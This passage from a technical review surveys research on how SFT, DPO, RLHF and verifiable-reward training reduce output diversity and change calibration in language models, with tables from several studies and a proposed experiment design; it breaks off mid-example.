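Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, separate the two kinds of loss. A model's default is what it suggests to someone who has stated no preference, such as a recipe with meat. The model is *steerable* if it can still suggest a good vegan recipe when asked. They tested defaults and steerability with everyday dilemmas in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. They trained models to favor one side of each of six such contrasts, using SFT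 on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

The models soon answered mostly from the side they were trained on by default, including on topics absent from training. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger. The models were trained on multiple-choice questions, but the effect eventually spread to answers they wrote in their own words.

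In most failures, the models could no longer identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view. Much more rarely, they recognized the answer but refused to give it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, so the knowledge was probably not permanently lost.

These experiments show that one-sided training can cause both losses, but not that it has done so in commercial models, whose training data mixes many aims. SFT also caused both, which suggests that how one-sided the data is matters more than whether it takes the form of preferences.

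### Counting only the good answers

Most of these measures ignore quality, and a model that writes nonsense will look very diverse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that are both valid and different in meaning. For *K* outputs, they define *effective semantic diversity* as

$$\frac{\text{number of distinct valid outputs}}{K}$$

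They applied the idea to open-ended programming tasks, which specify the input but leave the program's purpose to the model. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two programs are distinct if their results differ on at least one test input.

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, and 7 of those are distinct. A preference-tuned model also writes 32, of which 28 run, and 14 of those are distinct. If the score is the share of all 32 programs that both run and are distinct, the base model scores 7/32, or 0.22, and the tuned model scores 14/32, or 0.44. The tuned model repeats itself more among the programs that run, but it gives the user twice as many distinct working programs.

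Shypula and colleagues compared Llama models and their Tülu variants on 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts. The table shows the change in diversity from SFT to preference-tuned models, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Positive numbers mean the preference-tuned models were more varied.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
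| Variety of meaning among valid outputs only | −1.31 | not measured |

Preference-tuned models also had higher effective diversity than base models on both tasks. The objection to the usual account is therefore valid, within limits. Someone who samples many outputs and discards the bad ones, for example to brainstorm or make training data, may get more variety from a preference-tuned model.

The exact scores depend on debatable choices, though. The researchers compared models with a pairwise version of the measure, which counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same working program 16 times and fails another 16 times scores 0.52 out of 1, although it has produced only one distinct working program. Some of the gain over models that rarely produce working code may therefore come only from writing working code more often.

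For stories, a language model judged both quality and similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and each pair of stories scored

$$\text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

Two polished stories, each with a quality of 0.9, and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.24. Two rougher stories, each with a quality of 0.5, and a similarity of 0.3 score 0.18. If the judge had rated the rougher stories 0.6 for quality, they would have scored 0.25 and ranked higher. The ranking thus depends on how harshly the judge marks rough writing. AI judges also tend to reward the stylistic features that preference training teaches, which may favor the tuned models.

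The measure suits one person who takes many samples, but it is less suited to judging the effect on a whole culture. If thousands of people each keep asking until they get a story they like, only the good stories circulate, so the effect depends on how much those stories differ from one another. Shypula and colleagues made that comparison on the programming tasks, where preference-tuned models were less varied than SFT models.

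### Novelty, quality and variety

Much of the disagreement comes from treating creativity as one thing. *Novelty* is how far a work differs from what already exists, *quality* is how good it is, and *variety* is how much a writer's works differ from one another. A model's writing can have any of these without the others. The name "Elias" is rare in published novels, so the first lighthouse keeper a model named Elias was fairly novel, but the ten-thousandth adds no variety. "Time is a river" may be a good metaphor, but it isn't novel, and a model that keeps using it adds no variety. A base model sampled at a high temperature produces plenty of text that is novel and varied but low in quality.

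Readers who judge one story at a time can assess its quality and perhaps its novelty, but not how varied the model's stories are. In a small blind test by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, three readers compared ordinary model stories with stories from a method that nearly eliminates repeated names. Asked which was more creative, they chose the ordinary story in 7 of the 10 comparisons that had a clear winner. This result could be due to chance, but the readers showed no sign of penalizing the repeated names, which they had no way to notice. The raters who produce preference data can't notice such repetition either.

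### Does training in mathematics and code change the writing?

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where nothing rewards good prose. Evidence on how this affects writing is limited, and no major developer seems to have published a controlled comparison.

Results from open models suggest that verifiable rewards do little to help or harm creative writing. In the stories that Li and colleagues measured, RLVR neither restored the variety lost during DPO nor reduced it much further. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to an Olmo 3 base model kept nearly all of its variety in creative writing, but its stories won only about half of the quality comparisons. Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score fell during RLVR, which is a reason for caution, but AlpacaEval covers general requests, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse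 fiction.

Reasoning before writing doesn't seem to increase variety either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of four model families, and the reasoning versions repeated character names slightly more often.

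## Experiments that separate the reward from the training data

Suppose an RLHF model that summarizes Reddit posts produces more similar outputs than an RLVR model that solves competition problems. The reward could be responsible, but so could other differences in training. The summarizer probably imitated example summaries before reinforcement learning, while the problem solver may have started directly from a base model. Such models also train on different prompts, often with different algorithms and KL penalty strengths.

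Yin and colleagues point out that such comparisons change both the prompts and the reward, so they can't show which one caused a difference. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by following one family of models through its training stages or, more directly, by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the reward.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested an Olmo 3 base model and 12 models derived from it, each with 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included summarization, mathematics, code and story writing. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers.

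The Think models went through the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages described earlier, with two other models as teachers during SFT. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its SFT stage. They trained on another 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included several GPT models, and then went through their own DPO and RLVR stages. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and started reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

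The table shows how each stage changed embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models were trained with the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages. DPO removed about a tenth of the variety the Think model had left after SFT, but more than a third of what the Instruct model had left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model already had little variety for DPO to remove. But the preference pairs also differed, as the Instruct set added longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT.

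Instruct's SFT stage *raised* variety by 24 points. It started from a model that had already lost 62 points, and imitating the broader set of examples reduced that loss to 38. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that SFT does not inherently narrow a model. Further fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the variety of the target data, whether the model starts out too varied or not varied enough. This makes sense because the SFT loss is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of its examples, so examples from two teachers teach a narrow range of answers.

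Reasoning before answering might also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models answer without reasoning. Outside the three summarization tasks, diversity hardly changed on most tasks, so the format explains little of the overall loss. On the summarization tasks, however, embedding distance roughly doubled, for example from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that removing the reasoning never recovered diversity. The summaries also got worse, and the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%.

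RLVR also affected the two lines differently. On the school word problems in GSM8K, it left the Think model's variety unchanged but lowered the Instruct model's by 37 points, after DPO had raised it by 21. The effect of a verifiable reward evidently depends on the model it is used to train.

### How to read the 93%

The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence that verifiable rewards preserve variety than it seems. The RL-Zero models had improved little on most of these tests, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of the problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the finished Think model 93%.

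Longer training on code did change one RL-Zero model a great deal, raising its first-attempt score on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Embedding distance across all its answers was 0.44, close to the base model's 0.41. Among correct programs, it fell from 0.123 to 0.071, below the finished Instruct model's 0.091. A comparison of the programs' structure found almost no change. These figures are hard to interpret because the base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts, so its correct programs come from at most 23 problems.

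Karouzos and colleagues also argue that more specific rewards reduce variety more, since the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of its variety and one rewarded for working code kept 88%. The model trained on general requests doesn't fit this pattern, because it kept 87% when its results are averaged in the same way. In Olmo 3's main RLVR stage, another language model rates the answers to general chat. If that was also the reward here, a preference-like reward reduced variety about as much as a reward based on running tests, though on different prompts.

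Story writing shows most clearly how quality and variety can be confused. The finished Think and Instruct models kept 37% of the base model's variety, and GPT-4.1 mini chose their stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Their training didn't reward good stories, so these results don't show that a verifiable reward can improve writing while keeping it varied.

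Most of the trade happened during SFT, which accounted for 56 of the 63 points that the Think model lost on stories and brought its win rate to 97%. Instruct lost 49 points during SFT, which brought its win rate to 93%. It lost nine more during DPO, and its win rate rose by four points. The judge may be biased, however, because some of the Instruct examples came from GPT-4.1, a model closely related to the judge.

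### Removing mistakes or narrowing the correct answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate this from lost variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. The table compares the base model with the finished Think model on five of those tasks.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Think, all answers | Think, correct only |
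|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 |

On GSM8K, the distance fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones, so about 70% of the drop came from correct answers becoming more similar and the rest came from removing mistakes. The same calculation gives 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP.

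Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. IFEval has the highest share in both sets of figures, and both sets contradict the idea that the lost variety consisted only of wrong answers. But the base model's correct answers to GSM8K varied little to begin with. Their effective number was 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the Think model.

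The study shows that the training examples strongly affect when a model loses variety. It provides less evidence about human-preference rewards, because language models wrote or judged most of the preference pairs and DPO is not reinforcement learning with a reward model. The RLVR stages also started from models that had already lost different amounts of variety in earlier training, so a fair test of the reward would start from the same model each time.

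### The same stages in OLMo 2

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, followed the older OLMo 2 model, also with 7 billion parameters, and used a different measure. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and gave nine of them to a separate base model, which then had to predict the tenth. If a model keeps giving similar answers, the tenth is easy to predict. Their score is

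$$D = 2^{-h} \times a_{10}$$

where *a*<sub>10</sub> is the separate model's remaining surprise at the tenth answer, in bits per byte of text, averaged over different orderings. The quantity *h* is its average surprise at each answer when it sees that answer alone. Random text is always surprising, so it would score high on *a*<sub>10</sub>, but the first factor reduces its score.

They used 150 general instructions and 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for the variety of answers.

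| Stage | General instructions | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT caused about three-quarters of the total drop on general instructions and almost two-thirds on NoveltyBench. RLVR caused 5% or less on both. In the averages for the Olmo 3 Instruct line, SFT also caused the largest share of the drop and RLVR the smallest.

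This result agrees less well with Li, Zhu and colleagues' study of stories from a larger OLMo model, which lost more variety during DPO than during SFT. Which stage reduces variety more therefore seems to depend on the model, the task or the measure. Khoriaty and colleagues stopped each answer after 100 tokens, so their scores mostly reflect how answers begin. They also prompted the base model without the chat format they used for the later versions.

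All three studies found that RLVR had a small average effect when it came last. The earlier stages had already removed much of the variety, which weakens this result as evidence about the reward. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that in Tülu 3 the probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated at every stage from SFT to RLVR. It attributes the resulting confident errors to unconstrained reward optimization, but SFT optimizes no reward, so the concentration at that stage must have another cause.

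### Changing only the reward

Yin and colleagues came closer to isolating the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model using PPO with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Each run used 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training.

The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects or open-ended chat requests. A rule-based checker scored the mathematics answers, and a small checking model scored the web answers. In other runs, a reward model scored answers to the same prompts, and it was the only one of the three that could score chat responses.

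The table gives accuracy on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate, and pass@32 on the 90 problems from three recent AIME competitions.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 4.3% | 33.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 38.9% |
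| Web questions, checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 42.2% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 35.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 36.7% |

A model trained on mathematics with a checker and one trained on chat with a reward model do about equally well on MATH500, scoring 79.8% and 79.2% respectively, although only about 4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. But on AlpacaEval the chat model has a win rate of 61.2%, compared with 29.9% for the mathematics model.

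This comparison again changes both the prompts and the reward. In the two mathematics runs, which used the same problems in the same order, the reward model raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 4.4 points. Switching from mathematics to chat prompts under the same reward model added another 26.9 points. The ratio of these gains doesn't measure the relative importance of prompts and reward, because a checker can't score most chat requests. On web questions, which allow more kinds of answer, changing the reward alone added 12.7 points.

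In another configuration, two runs with different random seeds scored within 2.1 points of each other on nearly every benchmark, so the differences on MATH500 are too small to mean much. The effect on AlpacaEval is more reliable, because swapping the reward on mathematics prompts also raised the win rate by 3.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.6 points for a small Llama model. But the scores depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini replaced the original Qwen judge, the chat model's win rate fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics model's from 29.9% to 8.9%, though their ranking stayed the same.

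Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model improved performance on mathematics because it had learned to recognize sound reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not test random rewards, so their results can't rule out that the improvement needed very little information from the reward. When Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on open-ended prompts, random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 54.0% to 59.7%, and a reward model raised it to 59.6%. Random rewards did not help their 7-billion-parameter model.

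### What the swaps show about variety

Yin and colleagues studied how skills transfer, and pass@32 is their only result that bears on diversity. After training on the same mathematics problems, the model trained with the checker and the one trained with the reward model each solved 35 of the 90 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. On web questions, the checker-trained model solved 38 and the other solved 32. Such a difference would be expected if graded preferences narrow a model more, but a gap of six problems between single runs could easily be chance.

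Every trained model in the table covered more problems than the base model, which is further evidence that RLVR does not always shrink coverage. On the 2026 competition alone, however, the base model solved 11 of 30 problems, the model trained on mathematics with a checker solved 9, and the model trained on chat solved 8.

Equal coverage also doesn't mean equal variety, as the earlier counts of solution approaches showed. Yin and colleagues did not report how similar the answers were in meaning, how entropy changed or how well confidence matched accuracy.

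Jiang and colleagues compared variety under two rewards, one from a reward model and one based on example answers. The two rewards produced almost the same amount of shared wording, and taking the best of five answers raised the average score by roughly two points in each case. But both rewards gave graded scores, so this experiment didn't compare preferences with a simple check for correctness.

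For calibration, the nearest equivalent is *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which trained one Qwen3 model on identical data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. The expected calibration error was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO, and DPO showed a pattern similar to GRPO's. The training tasks were benchmarks with known answers, so the DPO pairs presumably reflected correctness more than taste, which makes this mainly a comparison of training methods. The starting model had also already been trained with reinforcement learning.

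### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train the same base model on the same prompts, once with each type of reward, and measure diversity and calibration. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The prompts would need answers that a program can check but that people can still have preferences about. For example, if the prompt is "Name an animal that lays eggs", a checker accepts both "hen" and "platypus", while a reward model may score one higher. Programming tasks with several good solutions would work too.

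A checker and a reward model differ in form as well as source, so two runs would not be enough to separate the effects of these differences. The following set of runs would separate them.

| Reward | What the run would help to isolate |
|---|---|
| Checker, right or wrong | The reference for the other runs |
| Reward model, full score | The usual preference reward |
| Reward model, reduced to pass or fail | The source of the reward, with its form held fixed |
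| Checker, with a bonus for some correct answers | The form of the reward, with its source held fixed |
| Random | Changes caused by the algorithm alone |

In the third run, researchers could set the pass mark so that about as many answers pass as with the checker. Each reward would need runs with and without a KL penalty, since theory predicts that the penalty preserves variety among correct answers only when they receive equal rewards. The rewards would have to be on comparable scales, or the same β would make the penalty stronger in some runs than in others. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would help show whether a model tends to collapse onto the same answer each time or onto whichever one happens to get ahead.

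Researchers should then compare the models at equal accuracy as well as after equal training, because a reward that raises accuracy faster may also narrow the range of answers sooner. For diversity, they should mainly count the different ideas or methods among *correct* answers. For calibration, they should ideally record token probability, agreement among samples and stated confidence on new questions, and report the Brier score along with the calibration error.

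If the pass-or-fail reward model preserved as much variety as the checker, the usual loss of variety under preference rewards would come mainly from graded scores. If it still narrowed the answers more than the checker did, the raters' tastes would be a more likely cause. If random rewards narrowed the answers just as much, neither reward would be the main cause.

These experiments would need relatively little compute. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight GPUs. Their two mathematics models were trained from the same starting point, with the same algorithm and sequence of prompts, so comparing their diversity and calibration would answer part of the question without any new training.

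## Calibration after preference training

A base model's confidence usually matches its accuracy fairly well, but preference training usually makes the match worse. This happens because the objectives used after pretraining differ from the pretraining loss.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Suppose a base model gives its favorite answer a probability of 70% on many trivia questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower the probability to 60% on all these questions and scale up the other answers to fill the gap. Where the favorite is right, the pretraining loss would rise by ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.15. Where it is wrong, the loss would fall by ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29. The average change is

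$$0.60 \times 0.154 - 0.40 \times 0.288 = -0.023$$

so the correction pays off. If the model can easily detect the questions on which it is overconfident, pretraining should find this saving. The same argument applies to underconfidence.

This reasoning works most directly when an answer is a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter. In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of the kind above, applied to all the wordings in the largest group at once, would lower its loss.

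The step from this theorem to real models is less certain, because Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make all "Sydney" answers less likely, it must adjust the probability of each possible first token according to how likely that token is to lead to Sydney. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct one.

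### Tests on base and instruct models

They ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. When the models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all the base models were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

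Instruct models, which are further trained to follow requests, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. That training typically mixes several methods, so these results can't isolate the effect of preference training. In a closer comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

This is what the theory would suggest, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. DPO also fits probabilities to data, but as *Know When You're Wrong* points out, it fits the probability that one answer beats another, not the probability of giving either answer. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a calibrated model after preference training, though it doesn't rule one out.

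Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident. For example, if 60% of a model's solutions to each problem reach the same answer and that answer is nearly always right, its confidence is 60% but its accuracy is close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can't tell what answer a long calculation will reach before doing it. To test this explanation, they trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were harder to predict this way tended to be worse calibrated.

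When instruct models reasoned, they were underconfident on the school math problems in GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems. Narrowing the range of answers can therefore improve calibration, as it would for a reasoning model whose most common answer is almost always right.

### From GPT-4 to current models

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after RLHF is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which showed that calibration got worse. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked for similar results in the reports on nine later models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. It is therefore hard to say whether the GPT-4 result still holds for leading commercial models.

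It does hold for recent open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper also tested the instruct models without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), computed from the probabilities of all four options.

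| Model | Base | Instruct, no chat template | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Most of the increase in ECE came from preference training, and little came from the chat template. The larger model in each family ended up better calibrated than the smaller one, so the problem may be milder in the largest models, though three pairs are weak evidence.

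These models had also gone through SFT and, in some cases, RLVR. *The Alignment Paradox* separates the stages for Tülu 3, using 22,267 factual questions. It counts an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 95%.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
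| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The paper emphasizes that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. But confident right answers nearly quadrupled too, so a better measure is the error share in the last column, which would be at most 5% for a calibrated model. That share roughly tripled, with SFT and DPO each adding about four points. SFT looks worse here than in the Mistral comparison, possibly because token probability also rises when only the wording becomes more uniform. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because other tables in the paper are inconsistent about whether instruct models were more or less accurate than their base models.

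### How narrowing raises confidence

Preference training can cause overconfidence even if the raters are calibrated and the reward model reproduces their choices exactly. Suppose raters compare two answers to each of many factual questions. They split 60 to 40 every time, and the majority is right on 60% of the questions. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1, as calculated earlier. The policy's most common answer is right 60% of the time in both cases, so the policy is calibrated at β = 1 but badly overconfident at β = 0.1.

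Preference training makes the policy miscalibrated on questions where the reward model doesn't reliably score right answers above wrong ones. On those questions, training raises the probability the policy assigns to the highest-scoring answer without any new evidence that the answer is correct.

In DPO, as in training a reward model, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows. *The Alignment Paradox* trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference data. Between the first pass and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.41 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. A version of DPO that capped the gap kept accuracy at 47.6%, but its ECE still rose to 0.36.

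Further SFT can correct much of this miscalibration. The Qwen3 model in *Know When You're Wrong* had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and SFT lowered its average ECE from 0.163 to the 0.034 mentioned earlier. The training data included questions asking whether an answer was correct, so SFT also trained the model to judge its own answers.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

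Preference training can also change what a model says about its confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High confidence scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently rated the same answer higher with a high confidence score than with a low one, whether it was the better or worse answer of its original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models rated the worse answer above the better one much more often than they had without scores.

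Common preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this directly. They may have generalized from raters' preference for assertive answers, or treated the number as a quality rating. The experiment varied only the number, so it doesn't measure how much reward models favor assertive wording.

Leng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO. In one run, no prompts asked for a confidence score; in another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, which exposed the policy to the reward model's bias. The table averages their results over six sets of questions that the model answered without reasoning first. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong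 ones.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 94% |
| PPO, no confidence requests | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 95% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 87% |

The last column equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every level, and is an upper limit otherwise. By this estimate, the SFT model already stated about 94% confidence on average while answering half the questions wrong, and ordinary PPO raised that confidence by only about one percentage point. For this model, ECE fell in nine of twelve tests because accuracy rose by more than confidence did, although the paper says that PPO worsened calibration. The effect was clearest in the run with confidence requests, where the model claimed near-certainty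 almost every time and its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

PPO-M and PPO-C are the paper's remedies. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training on answers with confidence scores, so that it prefers a high score on the better answer of each pair and a low score on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains the reward *r̂* for the rest, and compares that with a running average Δ of past rewards. With the stated confidence *s* between 0 and 1, the final reward is

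$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

High confidence raises the reward only for above-average answers. If the average reward is 1.0, a reward of 1.4 is adjusted to 1.72 at 90% confidence and 1.08 at 10%. A reward of 0.6 is adjusted to 0.28 at 90% confidence and 0.92 at 10%.

Both methods lowered ECE with little loss in general conversation scores. But AUROC barely changed, so the models mostly became less confident overall rather than better at recognizing their mistakes. The PPO-C reward is also linear in the stated confidence *s*, so the best choice is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the expected score is above average. A reward based on the Brier score doesn't have this flaw.

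A third remedy, which adds the same comparisons of confidence scores to DPO, had a larger effect. For a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO, it lowered average ECE on the same six sets from 0.40 to 0.26 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. Ordinary DPO on the same extra answer pairs, without the confidence scores, lowered ECE to 0.32, so about half the improvement in ECE came from the additional data. All of these methods treat the preferred answer as the one that deserves confidence, so they depend on the preferences being accurate.

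### Stated confidence or token probability

If preference training distorts a model's probabilities, asking the model for its confidence might work better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that, for models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples.

Later studies found exceptions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite one in which token probability did better on less common questions and another in which agreement among samples beat stated confidence. Their own experiment suggests such disagreements depend partly on how researchers measure token probability. They asked five instruct models to answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then measured the token probability of the same answers after the question alone and after the full prompt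 that had produced them.

| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | not given | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probability, full prompt | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Token probability had a lower average ECE than stated confidence with both prompts, which goes against the 2023 finding. Its average ECE was the same with each prompt, but the models were mostly underconfident after the bare question and overconfident after the full prompt. Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability measured after the bare question, and worse than token probability measured after the full prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE. The comparison isn't an exact replication, because Tian and colleagues estimated probabilities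 by sampling.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that instruct models were worse calibrated than base models when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. Average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruct models with the chat template. The same instruct models had a much lower ECE, 0.22, when it was measured from token probabilities, but the two tests differ. Token probabilities for the four options add up to 100%, so confidence in one option limits confidence in the rest. For stated percentages, the researchers asked about each option separately, so a model could answer 90% for all four.

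A model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated may still have a better estimate internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads an estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity and adjusts that activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold, which suggests that much of the error arises when the model turns its internal estimate into words.

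### Greater confidence in a model's own answers

The chat template also affects stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six instruct models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer, word for word, appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

On average, the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured from the probability of replying "true", 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when they chose from a verbal scale. A tendency to flatter the user would have produced the opposite result. As a remedy, the researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. Average ECE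 was 0.10 to 0.26 lower with this arrangement, depending on how they measured confidence.

Part of that improvement may come from the test's design. The models judged all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, so almost any overall drop in confidence would have reduced ECE. The gain may be smaller for answers a model has chosen itself, which are right much more often.

Kim and Kang found a weaker version of the same tendency when the prompt did not name an answer's author. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Without an author's name, the likely reason is agreement with the answer's content. Neither experiment followed a model through its training stages, so it is unclear whether this extra confidence comes from preference training or simply from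 learning to write in the assistant's role.

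## Calibration after training on verifiable rewards

Training with an answer key removes one source of overconfidence, because wrong answers get no reward however confident they sound. A model can still become overconfident even when the answer key is perfect, because a correctness reward depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how confident the model was.

### The best guess and the honest probability

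Suppose many questions look alike to a model, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. A calibrated base model assigns a probability of 70% to A and 30% to B. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 70% of the time.

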